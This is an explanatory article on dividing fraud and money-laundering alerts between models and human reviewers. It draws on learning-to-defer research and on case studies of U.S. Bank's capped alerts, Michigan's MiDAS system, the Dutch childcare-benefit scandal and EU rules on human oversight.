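Of the six possible assignments, the cheapest gives A to Rui and C to Ines and leaves B to the model, for a total of €78. The model would have cost €124 on its own. Chow's rule would send A and B to the analysts, since the model is expected to do worst on those. That costs at least €92, with Ines on A and Rui on B, because neither analyst does much better than the model on B. Giving A to Ines, who is the best at it, and C to Rui costs €94, because Rui does hardly better than the model on C.

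DeCCaF's own formula gives the same answer here, but it wouldn't always, because it weights probabilities for cost only within each alert. It then adds them up with every alert counting equally, even if a mistake on one would probably cost much more than a mistake on another.

### The test on simulated applications

Alves and colleagues used a public dataset of one million synthetic applications, modelled on real ones, of which 1.1% are fraudulent. They created a team of nine simulated analysts for each of six scenarios, which combined two alert rates with three cost ratios. At first, each alert went to a random analyst to produce about 2,900 verdicts per analyst for training. DeCCaF then divided new alerts, giving the fraud model and each analyst roughly a tenth.

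The table gives the average cost per 100 alerts, counting a missed fraud as 1 and a wrong rejection as λ. The one-vs-all method, from *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2023), models each analyst separately. In this test, an alert went to the next-best analyst when the best one had no time left.

| Honest applications flagged | λ | Reject every alert | Fraud model alone | Random assignment | One-vs-all | DeCCaF |
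|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0114 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.057 | 4.79 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 0.285 | 23.95 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 0.0114 | 1.05 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 0.057 | 5.27 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 0.285 | 26.36 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

The paper reports an average cut of 8.4% in the cost of mistakes but doesn't specify the baseline. Averaged over the six rows, the cut is about 9% compared with one-vs-all and 13% compared with random assignment. Random assignment is the more useful comparison for a bank that now hands out alerts in no particular order. In the second row, DeCCaF lowers the cost of mistakes by the equivalent of 0.6 missed frauds per 100 alerts compared with random assignment, without adding staff.

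These costs cover only the alerts. At the 5% setting, the alert model had a recall of 52% over the months used to train and test the system, so nearly half of the fraudulent applicants got an account without anyone reviewing their applications, however well the alerts were assigned.

In the two scenarios with the lowest λ, the second model did worse than chance at predicting when analysts would be right, ranking their correct decisions above their wrong ones less than half the time. A shortage of examples may explain this. At that λ, missed frauds make up nearly half of the cost of the simulated analysts' mistakes, but they occurred in only 0.3% of the alerts, or about nine of each analyst's 2,900 verdicts. At the 5% alert rate, DeCCaF beat random assignment in only 14 of 25 runs, which could easily be luck. At the 15% rate, it still did so in 22 of 25. The paper notes that a system can improve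 results by choosing well which alerts to leave with the fraud model, even when it can't tell the analysts' good decisions from their bad ones.

Estimates of this kind are also likely to fail on a new type of fraud, since nobody has a record of handling it. Pearson therefore first checks whether an application resembles the training data. If it doesn't, the system ignores the estimates and sends the application to the available analyst with the best overall record. This brings back part of Chow's idea, that the model should decline cases it can't judge reliably, but only for unfamiliar applications. One that is merely ambiguous still goes to whoever is most likely to judge it correctly.

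### The best method depends on the team

Testing a method with nine analysts of one type can't show whether it would work for a different team. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) simulated 50 analysts in four groups. Standard analysts rely on about twelve facts in the application as well as the model's score. Of the other three groups, one follows the score closely, one relies on fewer facts, and one wrongly rejects older customers more often.

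They compared three ways of assigning cases. The simple one uses only the model's score. It rejects the 5% of applications with the highest scores, gives the next highest to randomly chosen analysts until the analysts run out of time, and accepts the rest. The other two predict the cost of each analyst's mistakes. One is greedy, taking cases one by one and giving each to the best analyst still free, and the other uses a solver to assign the whole batch at once. The table shows total costs when analysts could take up to half of each batch of 5,000 applications. With the model alone, the total cost was 918.

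| Team | Simple, by score | Greedy | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four groups mixed | 750 | 776 | 768 |
| Standard | 731 | 757 | 777 |
| Follow the score closely | 814 | 905 | 784 |
| Rely on fewer facts | 764 | 758 | 737 |
| Biased against older customers | 712 | 712 | 682 |

The simple method performed best with the mixed and standard teams, and the solver performed best with the other three. Alves and colleagues suggest that those three teams are easier to predict because one or a few facts largely determine their mistakes. Assigning analysts based on predictions that are only roughly right can produce worse results than assigning them at random. For the team that followed the score closely, the greedy method lost nearly all the benefit the analysts could add.

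The totals don't show how errors differed by age. The model alone wrongly rejected older applicants about three times as often as younger ones. With the mixed team, the simple method slightly widened this gap, while the solver slightly narrowed it because it used predictions that accounted for the analysts' general tendency to wrongly reject older people. A bank that cares about this gap might accept the solver's higher cost, 768 compared with 750.

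*A benchmarking framework and dataset for learning to defer in human-AI decision-making*, a later study of the 50 analysts by Alves, Leitão and colleagues, tested more methods on 30,000 alerts. It again found that the methods' ranking changed considerably depending on which analysts were available. A published ranking is therefore a poor guide for a bank, which would have to compare the methods, including the simple one, on its own analysts' past decisions.

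### What simulated analysts leave out

A program produces each simulated analyst's verdict by taking the true answer and reversing it with a probability that depends on the application and the model's score. This makes some analysts better at some kinds of application, as in a real team. But the fraud model is not given the true answer, so the simulated analysts have information that the model lacks. Real analysts may have no such advantage, and Amarasinghe and colleagues suspected that the merchant's analysts had none.

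The DeCCaF experiment also required each analyst's errors to cost no more than 70% of what rejecting every alert would cost. In four of the six scenarios, the fraud model failed to meet that standard in the test. So the finding that analysts improve on the model mostly follows from an assumption of the experiment. The comparison between ways of assigning alerts is more informative because every method used the same analysts.

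A real bank would also have less information about its analysts' mistakes. In the scenario with the 5% alert rate and λ at 0.057, the analysts rejected about 34% of the alerts, and nearly three quarters of the people they rejected were honest. The second model could learn from these mistakes because the dataset records whether each application was fraudulent. A bank that refuses someone an account usually doesn't find out whether that person was honest, so it would know much more about its analysts' wrong acceptances than about their wrong rejections.

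Simulated analysts also do not react to the system. Alves and colleagues point out that a good analyst might receive all the hardest cases, make more mistakes as a result, and look worse at the next performance review. They suggest regularly giving each analyst some randomly chosen alerts, which would allow a fair comparison between colleagues and show whether anyone's strengths had changed since the last training.

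Later research has moved only partly towards testing with real people. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) used labels that people had given to small photographs, but it pooled them into three "experts" and added errors to make each one a specialist. One was reliable only on frogs, horses, ships and trucks. The method learned to send pictures to suitable experts, and the experts it chose were right much more often than those chosen by a version of Chow's rule that picked one at random whenever the model was less than 50% sure. Kesgin's *HCCD-DS v2* (2026), a new benchmark for decisions that people make with AI advice, also simulates the people. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) states that its analysis does not cover experts who change their behaviour or experts who are sometimes unavailable, and any fraud team has both.

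Language models have entered this research as the system that defers. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, had Qwen models answer mathematics and medical exam questions, and used the agreement between repeated answers as a sign of confidence. For each level of agreement, the system estimates how often the model is right, and it defers the question when

estimated accuracy < 1 − *M*/*c*,

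where *c* is the cost of a wrong answer and *M* is the cost of adding one more question to the experts' queue. If the experts answer at once, *M* is just the price of asking them, and this is Chow's rule again. With a mistake at €100 and a question at €10, the system defers any answer that is less than 90% likely to be right. If a backlog raises *M* to €30, it defers only those below 70%. In the medical test, taking the queue into account reduced the total cost whenever the experts couldn't keep up.

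The study assumes that experts are always right, so it doesn't address the objection that led to learning to defer. It does deal with selective labels, a problem that the DeCCaF experiment avoided. The system can check an answer only if it defers the question to an expert, so Saketos and colleagues assume the worst about the model until expert answers show otherwise. The system therefore sends more questions to the experts at the start and fewer as evidence builds up.

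## U.S. Bank: alerts capped to fit the number of investigators

A cardholder whose money disappears usually complains, so a card company eventually hears about many of the frauds it missed. Nobody complains to the bank in this way about money laundering, the practice of hiding the criminal origin of money by moving it through accounts and businesses. The customer who moves the money is often the criminal or works for one, and the victims of the original crime may never have dealt with the bank. A bank that doesn't search for laundering is unlikely to learn of it, so US law requires banks to search and to report what they find.

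### From a transaction to a report

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and its regulations require a bank to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) on transactions totalling at least $5,000 if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime, that the customer is trying to evade the reporting rules, or that the transactions have no apparent lawful purpose. The bank files the report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, and police and prosecutors can use it.

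The FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual for examiners of US banks, describes how a bank decides whether to report suspicious activity. Monitoring software, an employee or a police request draws attention to an account. An investigator studies the customer's history and business and recommends whether to report, and then a manager or committee decides. The bank has 30 days to file a report, or 60 if it can't name a suspect. In urgent cases it must also telephone the authorities immediately. The filing period starts when the bank has reason to think the activity is suspicious, which is usually after a review and not when the software raises the alert. An alert can therefore wait unread for weeks without the bank missing the deadline, although the manual calls for reviews within a reasonable time.

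The bank must not tell the customer about a report. But an investigator may still ask the customer what a payment was for or where the money came from, which US regulators confirmed in September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). The answer is less reliable than a cardholder's because a launderer has a strong reason to lie.

Large banks find most of their cases through transaction monitoring, in which software compares transactions with rules or with the customer's usual behaviour. A typical rule flags several cash deposits of about $3,000 that add up to $30,000 within 15 days. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers split their deposits to avoid this. U.S. Bank, then the fifth largest bank in the United States, began using a program called SearchSpace in 2004. Once a month, the program scored each transaction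 for how unusual it was for that customer. The bank later added 22 rules, which it called queries, to detect particular signs of laundering.

### How the bank limited its alerts

FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* and the US Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, both from February 2018, describe what went wrong. The bank's parent company accepted the *Statement of Facts* as accurate.

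The vendor of SearchSpace had recommended a fixed number of scored alerts per month, instead of a threshold above which every case would raise an alert. U.S. Bank grew over the next five years but cut this number from 1,500 to 500. In its memos, the bank usually said that investigators should concentrate on the queries, which were better at finding suspicious activity. But it undermined this reason by also capping the six queries that raised the most alerts. For wire transfers, staff picked a few cases from a long list. In June 2013, the list had more than 57,000 customers, some possibly counted twice, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100.

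A separate rule stopped the queries from raising an alert on any account that had already had one in the past 90 days, however suspicious the new activity was and even if the first alert had led to a SAR. An account that had just attracted suspicion could therefore get less scrutiny than an ordinary one. When the bank checked three of its queries in 2013, it found that the rule had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts.

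The bank had between 25 and 30 investigators for most of this time, and only about 30 in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion. It paid them less than its competitors did, and some left for other banks. In December 2009 the officer in charge of the programme wrote to the chief compliance officer that the number of suspicious activity reports would be 47% higher than in 2007, with only 15.6% more staff, and that the staff were already "stretched dangerously thin". He got no reply and wrote again in April 2010. Several months later the bank hired two more investigators.

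The bank replaced that officer in 2012, and his successor ordered an end to the fixed number of scored alerts. Staff then set a score threshold, as good practice recommends, but chose one that would produce roughly 500 alerts a month. The actual number stayed between 380 and 610. The threshold would have looked ordinary to anyone who saw only the new settings, so an examiner has to ask how a bank chose its threshold as well as what it is.

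### Testing just below the limits

The bank knew from its own tests that the caps were causing it to miss suspicious activity. From at least 2007, it used a simple form of below-threshold testing, in which investigators took a small sample of cases that had fallen just short of raising an alert and reviewed them as if they had raised one. By October 2009, 17 of 47 such cases had led to a SAR. (The officer's memo gives this as 26%, but 17 out of 47 is 36%.) In the year to November 2011, an average of 50% did, according to FinCEN. The US Department of Justice gives a range of 30% to 80% across the four queries that the bank tested.

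Those rates are unusually high. *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, found that 19 banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed just over 640,000 SARs, or one for every 25 alerts. Loosening a threshold normally adds alerts that are less likely to warrant a SAR than those the bank already reviews. At U.S. Bank, half the cases just beyond the limit warranted one, a far higher share than the survey's average.

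Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank didn't have enough investigators to handle more alerts. In April 2012 it stopped the testing. According to the minutes, most of the suspicious customers just below the thresholds would eventually cross them and be reviewed then. The employee who came up with this explanation admitted that it rested on a small sample, in which fewer than half of the customers had crossed. According to the Justice Department, the bank stopped mainly because the tests kept finding suspicious activity that it was not going to investigate. The colleague who wrote the minutes left that reason out partly because he knew the regulator could ask to see them.

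The 50% figure describes only cases close to the limits. When the bank later lifted the caps and re-examined old transactions, it got 24,179 additional alerts and filed 2,121 SARs, about one for every eleven alerts. The re-examination also covered some transfers and high-risk customers that the caps had not affected, but it suggests that 50% would have been much too high an estimate for everything the bank had ignored. A bank can sample cases just below a threshold to decide whether to move it, but to estimate how much it is missing in total, it needs a random sample of all the cases it didn't review.

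Suppose 10,000 cases went unreviewed last month, and investigators pick 200 of them at random and find 10 that are bad. That is 5%, so the best estimate is that the bank missed 500. A different 200 would have given a somewhat different answer, and the usual measure of that variation is the standard error:

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 200) = 0.0154, or about 1.5 percentage points.

A 95% range is roughly two standard errors on either side of the estimate, or 2% to 8%, so the bank probably missed between 200 and 800 bad cases. (A method better suited to small counts gives about 270 to 900.) If the ordinary alerts led investigators to another 500 bad cases that month, the bank's recall is about 50%, but it could be from 38% to 71%.

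At 20 minutes per case, the sample takes 67 hours. Halving the width of the range would take four times as many cases and 267 hours. The bank may not need that precision, because even 200 missed cases could justify changing the thresholds. It should use the same standard of proof for sampled cases as for ordinary alerts, since a reviewer who expects to find nothing may look less carefully.

### What the caps cost

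The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the bank's main regulator, had repeatedly warned the bank against fitting its monitoring to the size of its staff. Bank officials avoided telling the regulator that they were doing so. In early 2014 a new examiner who had worked at the bank found evidence of the limits, and that summer the bank hired outside lawyers to investigate.

The review of old transactions showed that the bank had failed to report more than $318 million of suspicious activity because alerts were suppressed. The bank filed 1,528 late SARs on that activity. Since the review covered only a few six-month periods, the true number of missing reports was probably much higher. FinCEN fined the bank $185 million for this and other failures, such as not monitoring money transfers by people who had no account there. U.S. Bank paid $70 million of the fine to the Treasury, and FinCEN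 treated the rest as covered by the $528 million that the bank's parent company forfeited to the Justice Department.

In 2020 FinCEN also fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000. Two subordinates had told him the caps made the monitoring inadequate, and staff had warned him in memos about the shortage of investigators. By 2018 the bank had 228 people whose work included investigating alerts, and had spent more than $200 million improving the programme.

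More investigators would not have caught everything. In April 2011 the software raised an alert on an account linked to the brother of Scott Tucker, a payday lender whom a federal court later convicted of racketeering and money laundering. An investigator found 17 withdrawals of up to $250,000 and a series of $50,000 payments from Tucker's companies, and sent the branch a list of questions. An employee there replied that he was "hesitant to contact this customer due to the valuable relationship". The investigator apparently couldn't make the branch answer and, with the filing deadline approaching, closed the alert without an explanation for the withdrawals and without filing a SAR.

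### How many investigators a queue needs

The documents don't give the time that U.S. Bank's investigators spent on each alert, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose a bank gets 1,000 alerts a day, each takes 20 minutes to review, and an analyst has six productive hours a day. Each analyst can review 18 alerts a day, so the bank needs 56 analysts to review them all. If it has only 30, they can review 540, and the backlog grows by 460 a day. After 20 working days, 9,200 alerts are waiting. If the analysts take them in order, an alert that arrives then will wait 17 working days.

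Putting the queue in a better order changes which alerts the analysts reach, but 460 a day still go unread. If a manager tells the 30 analysts to finish all 1,000, they have less than 11 minutes for each and review carelessly, which is harder to see than a backlog. Otherwise the bank has to hire more people or generate fewer alerts. In its manual, the FFIEC tells examiners that banks should not fit the volume of alerts "solely" to existing staff, so a bank may consider its capacity if it also has evidence about the risk in the cases it drops.

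Even 56 analysts are barely enough. They can review 1,008 alerts a day, so if one is ill, the backlog grows by 10 alerts that day. Alerts also arrive unevenly and some take much longer than others. The simplest queue model has one reviewer, alerts that arrive at random, and randomly varying handling times. If ρ is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy, the average wait before a review begins is

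wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × average handling time.

At 80% the wait is 0.8/0.2, or four handling times, and at 95% it is 19. Waits climb steeply because a reviewer can clear a backlog only in the time left over from new alerts, which is 20% in the first case and 5% in the second. The table uses a handling time of 20 minutes and also shows a team of 30 reviewers who share one queue.

| Share of time busy | Average wait, one reviewer | Average wait, team of 30 |
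|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 hour 20 minutes | about half a minute |
| 90% | 3 hours | 3 minutes |
| 95% | 6 hours 20 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 33 hours | 1 hour |

The waits are in working hours. They are much shorter with a large team because an analyst is nearly always about to finish a case. The team loses much of that advantage if each analyst has a separate list, which is a drawback of systems that assign every alert to the analyst most likely to judge it correctly. In both columns the wait rises fastest when analysts are busy almost all the time, so a bank that wants to absorb absences and busy days should plan for some idle time. The bank in the example would need 66 analysts to keep them busy about 85% of the time.

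Twenty minutes may also be far too short for a case that looks serious. In the Bank Policy Institute's *BPI Survey Finds FinCEN Significantly Underestimates SAR Filing Demands* (2024), banks reported spending 21.41 hours on each SAR filed, compared with an official estimate of 1.98 hours. If one alert in 25 leads to a SAR, 1,000 alerts lead to 40 SARs, which would take 856 hours at the banks' figure, or one working day for 143 people. The institute was arguing that the reporting rules are too burdensome, and the figure may include work that alert analysts don't do. But a bank that staffs only for the first look at each alert will probably hire too few people.

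### Alerts that lead nowhere

The low yield of alerts makes this work harder to defend. In 2017, 24 out of 25 alerts at the 19 surveyed banks didn't lead to a SAR. The Bank Policy Institute found that, at the banks that kept track, police or other agencies followed up on a median of 4% of SARs. Multiplying the two rates gives roughly one follow-up for every 625 alerts. Agencies can use a SAR without contacting the bank, so more than 4% may have been useful. Smaller banks can have even lower yields. Napier AI, which sells monitoring software, cites a community bank that reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018, investigated 60 and filed nine SARs.

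A bank with such a record has good reason to drop some alerts, since its investigators could spend the time on better cases, but the average yield doesn't show which alerts to drop. A query that produces one SAR from 800 alerts may be worth restricting while another at the same bank needs a looser threshold, and the bank can distinguish them only by testing on both sides of each threshold. U.S. Bank had that information for four queries, but it cut the testing instead of the unproductive alerts.

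US regulators have recently tried to reduce low-value work. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued with four banking regulators, says that banks don't have to file a SAR just because a cash transaction is close to $10,000, or carry out a separate review after every SAR to see whether the activity has continued. Many banks had treated these reviews as compulsory because of a suggestion FinCEN made in 2000. The answers don't change the law, and banks must still have reasonable ways of noticing further suspicious activity, so they don't permit a blanket 90-day block like U.S. Bank's.

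They also say that a bank need not record why it decided against filing a SAR. Skipping this record saves time because most reviews end without a filing, but the records can help a bank check whether its analysts are clearing alerts correctly. A bank could keep a short reason for most cleared alerts and a full one for a random sample, which would preserve most of the benefit with little extra work.

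In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a larger change, a rule titled *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs*, that would let banks move staff and money from low-risk customers to high-risk ones. Under existing guidance, banks should already match their efforts to risk, as the law firm Orrick notes in *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026), so the bigger difference may be in enforcement. Once a bank has properly set up its programme, regulators could take certain actions only over the most serious failures in running it. The rule was still a proposal in late October 2026, according to Morrison Foerster, and would take effect a year after the final version.

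Not everyone thinks that American banks need lighter supervision. Appel (2026), in *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals*, reports that three bodies have found US efforts inadequate, including the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards on money laundering. The proposal probably wouldn't excuse a bank like U.S. Bank, whose managers kept the caps for at least five years despite their own test results. But it could make regulators slower to act against a bank that never ran the tests, because they would have much less evidence that its failures were serious.

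## Benefit fraud in Michigan and the Netherlands, and the law on human involvement

U.S. Bank left alerts unread because it had too few people to read them, while Michigan's unemployment agency treated alerts as proof of fraud. From October 2013 to August 2015, the agency's software could flag someone for benefit fraud, send them a questionnaire, find them guilty and take their tax refund before any employee had looked at the case. The state later withdrew most of these findings. In the Netherlands, a scandal followed even though officials did check the parents whom a risk model had picked out.

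### How MiDAS found people guilty

The agency named its software the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. The agency had asked bidders for a system that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention", according to *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* (2021), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by people MiDAS had accused. The older system had required staff to use their judgement, and its notices had given people specific facts about the accusation.

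An appeal ruling in the same lawsuit, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (2023), describes the process. An investigation usually began when a former employer objected to a claim, or when MiDAS compared someone's benefits with their earnings. The earnings records covered a whole quarter, so MiDAS spread the money evenly over 13 weeks. Suppose a woman claims benefits in January, starts a job in March and earns $1,300 by the end of the month. MiDAS would assume she had earned $100 every week since New Year, and so had been working while she claimed benefits. The district court called such figures "falsified evidence".

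MiDAS then sent her a questionnaire that didn't contain the word "fraud" or explain why the agency was suspicious. One question was whether she had intentionally given false information, but answering "no" had no effect. Another was why she believed she was entitled to benefits. The outcome depended on which of eight answers she ticked, and none of them was that she had met the conditions.

| Reply | Result |
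|---|---|
| She needed the money, or someone else filed the claim or the reports for her | Fraud |
| She made one of four kinds of mistake, such as reporting her pay after tax | Repayment, but no fraud |
| "Other" | The case left the automatic process |
| No reply within ten days | Fraud |

If a thief had claimed benefits in her name, she would have answered that someone else filed the claim, and MiDAS would have found her guilty of the thief's fraud.

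The US Department of Labor later found that most of the automatic fraud findings came from people who hadn't replied. The ten days to reply included the time the letter spent in the post. MiDAS searched back over six years, so many people had stopped claiming long before. It sent notices to whatever address it had on file or put them in online accounts that people no longer opened. Thousands of letters came back undelivered, and nobody followed them up. Michigan counted a failure to reply as fraud, whereas a card company eventually counts a payment as genuine if the customer doesn't dispute it.

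The penalty was four times the benefits, on top of repaying them, with interest of 1% a month. For $400 of benefits from four years earlier, the total came to $3,232. If the person didn't protest within 30 days, the finding became final and the agency could take their tax refunds and part of their wages. Its notices gave a phone number for questions, but state auditors found that more than 90% of calls to it went unanswered.

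Protesting in time didn't always help. In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022). He protested online, and the agency passed the case to the state's hearing office, which sent it back. In June 2015 the agency took his tax refund. In September it finally read what he had submitted, concluded that he had been entitled to every payment, and returned the money.

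Much of the detail about MiDAS comes from Judge Batchelder's partial dissent in the appeal, and no jury had tested it. Her two colleagues ruled that the plaintiffs could not sue two of the agency's managers, because no earlier case had clearly established that the questionnaires and notices were unlawful. But they also thought the programme "difficult to defend as a matter of policy" and saw no sense in letting a computer make findings that depend on a person's intent.

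### What the state's review found

The best-known figure about MiDAS is that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported it from a first batch of cases, and Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) put the count at 20,965 wrong findings out of 22,427. The plaintiffs in the *Cahoo* case relied heavily on the 93% figure, but their lawyers later conceded that they had taken it from news articles and that the state had never produced the audit report they had cited.

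*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) reports that staff had reviewed a final total of 62,784 cases in which someone had received a fraud penalty and not appealed.

| How the agency reached the finding | Cases | Reversed on review | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By computer program | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
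| By computer program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

Another 4,955 cases had already gone through appeals, bringing the total to 67,739, one fewer than in the state's evidence to the court. If the first batch is part of the 40,195, the reversal rate among the rest was about 74%, so the first batch's 93% rate was unusually high.

A reversal meant that the agency withdrew the accusation of fraud. In most of these cases the person had received too much money but hadn't meant to cheat, and would have owed the overpayment but not the fourfold penalty.

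The error rate was about half as high when investigators were involved, but the difference may not be entirely due to their work, because the two groups contained different kinds of people. Anyone who ticked "Other" left the automatic process, while those who never saw the questionnaire stayed in it. People who write back with an explanation may differ in many ways from people whose letters went to an old address.

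The figures also leave out the investigators' successes, because the review covered only people who had received a penalty. If an investigator dropped an accusation, the case appears in neither row. Suppose investigators received 100 flagged cases and 85 of the people were innocent, the same share as in the computer group. If they cleared 73 of those 85, they would have caught 86% of the errors, and 12 of the remaining 27 findings (44%) would be wrong. If instead only 44 of the 100 were innocent and the investigators cleared nobody, they would have caught no errors, but the error rate in the table would still be 44%.

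Even the division of cases into the two groups is uncertain. In May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* put roughly 28,000 cases in the group with "some level of staff involvement" and a little over 20,000 in the other group. Three months later, the group with staff involvement had shrunk and the other had nearly doubled. The August announcement doesn't explain the change.

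The May figures help explain why so many findings failed even when staff had taken part. By then the agency had reversed 6,872 of the 14,454 cases it had reviewed from that group. In 72% of the reversals, the original finding rested on averaged wages, a practice the Department of Labor had since disallowed. Reviewers dropped these cases unless the employer supplied a record of each week's pay. Employers often didn't, so reviewers may have cleared some people who had cheated. Still, staff had let thousands of accusations stand on weekly wages that nobody had recorded. Like the online merchant's analysts, they were working from the same data as the machine. In another 15% of the reversals, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new, which it could have done before accusing them.

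### Officials who didn't know why the model chose a family

The Dutch tax administration pays working parents an advance towards the cost of childcare and checks afterwards whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a model that learned from past cases to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials checked the ones with the highest scores. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International found that these officials got no information about why an application had scored highly.

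Not having Dutch nationality was one of the facts that raised the score. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that using nationality in this way was unlawful and discriminatory. An official who had seen nationality listed as a reason might have objected, or at least given it no weight. An official who had been told that a family claimed more hours of childcare than seemed plausible could have asked the childcare provider for its records. But officials weren't given reasons, so they knew only that the system had flagged the family as suspicious, and had to search the whole file for something wrong.

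Such a search will often find a small defect, perhaps a missing signature or a payment without a receipt. As the tax administration applied the rules, parents could lose the benefit for the entire year over such a defect, and some owed tens of thousands of euros. The affair affected tens of thousands of parents. A parliamentary committee concluded in *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020) that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned in January 2021.

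The model was only one way for a family to come under suspicion. In many cases, a special anti-fraud team investigated a childcare agency and stopped the benefits of its customers. In 2017, the National Ombudsman examined one such investigation, which had affected more than 200 families. People chose those targets, so the scandal can't be used to measure the harm from the model's score. The harsh repayment rule applied to both groups of families, and an official who checked a file perfectly would still have had to apply it.

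### What a reviewer needs in order to decide

An official in either country could have looked at every case and still had little influence on the decisions. Michigan's investigators needed to know that the weekly wages were averages, and the Dutch officials needed to know what had raised the score. But explanations alone may not be enough, since they didn't improve the decisions of the online merchant's analysts. An explanation is useful when the reviewer can check it against something outside the model, such as a payslip or a phone call to the claimant.

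Reviewers also need time. Michigan made about 67,740 fraud findings in 22 months. If each had taken an hour to review, and investigators had six productive hours a day, the agency would have needed about 26 investigators. It would have needed more to cover the flagged cases that didn't end in a fraud finding, but it could probably have afforded them. According to Judge Batchelder, the agency's operating fund grew by $152 million while MiDAS was in use.

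A reviewer who has the facts and the time must also be free to disagree. When people appealed MiDAS findings, the agency began sending its reasons to the judges without the other side present. Some judges expressed concern, and the agency removed them from fraud appeals. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer and former director of the agency, testified that he had repeatedly advised against letting decision trees find fraud, and that nobody acted on his advice. In the Netherlands, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the benefits office, wrote in a 2017 memo that the office had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. An organisation can check for this problem by counting how often reviewers overrule the system and tracking what happens afterwards to those decisions and to the reviewers.

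The accused person is often the best source of missing information, but only if the notice is specific. If the letter had said "we believe you earned $100 a week in January," the woman in the example could have replied that she started in March. The district court noted that adding a basic reason to the questionnaire would have cost the state little. The agency also ignored a recommendation from one of its contractors for a clearer form, with a title that mentioned fraud and the amount at stake.

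An appeal has to come before the penalty takes effect, and the person needs to see the evidence. Claimants arrived at Michigan's hearings without any of the agency's records, because nobody at the hearings had access to MiDAS. Compensation came much later. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that people could sue the state for damages, and that a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people in January 2024. The number of people was small partly because an earlier ruling had limited who was eligible (State of Michigan, 2022). Three of the four remaining plaintiffs in the *Cahoo* case had gone bankrupt by then.

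### How the law defines human involvement

Michigan law already required human involvement. The agency had to "designate representatives who shall promptly examine claims", and the district court ruled that a computer program is not a representative. In September 2015 the Department of Labor wrote to the agency that an automated system may not make fraud findings, and that every finding needs a complete investigation and a chance to rebut the allegations beforehand. The agency's director had switched off automatic fraud decisions a month earlier, after staff warned her that MiDAS was finding fraud too often, but she still argued that no federal rule prohibited such decisions.

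The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions for some contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

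A finding by MiDAS alone would plainly fall under Article 22. It is harder to say whether a decision is "solely" automated when an official signs it without much thought. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, human involvement must be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

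The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives lenders scores for how likely people are to repay. After a lender refused a woman a loan, SCHUFA wouldn't tell her in detail how it had calculated her score. It argued that it only produced scores and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the law would have a gap, because the lender doesn't know how the score was calculated and the agency would have no duty to explain it.

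According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. A company could therefore measure how often its employees depart from the score, but careful reviewers will also nearly always agree with a score that is nearly always right. The company would learn more by measuring how often they accept scores known to be wrong. It is also debatable whether the judgment applies to a system like the Dutch one, where a high score led to a check and an official then decided about the benefit.

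Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and "disregard, override or reverse the output". The Act also requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include deciding who gets public benefits and reclaiming them. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for such uses.

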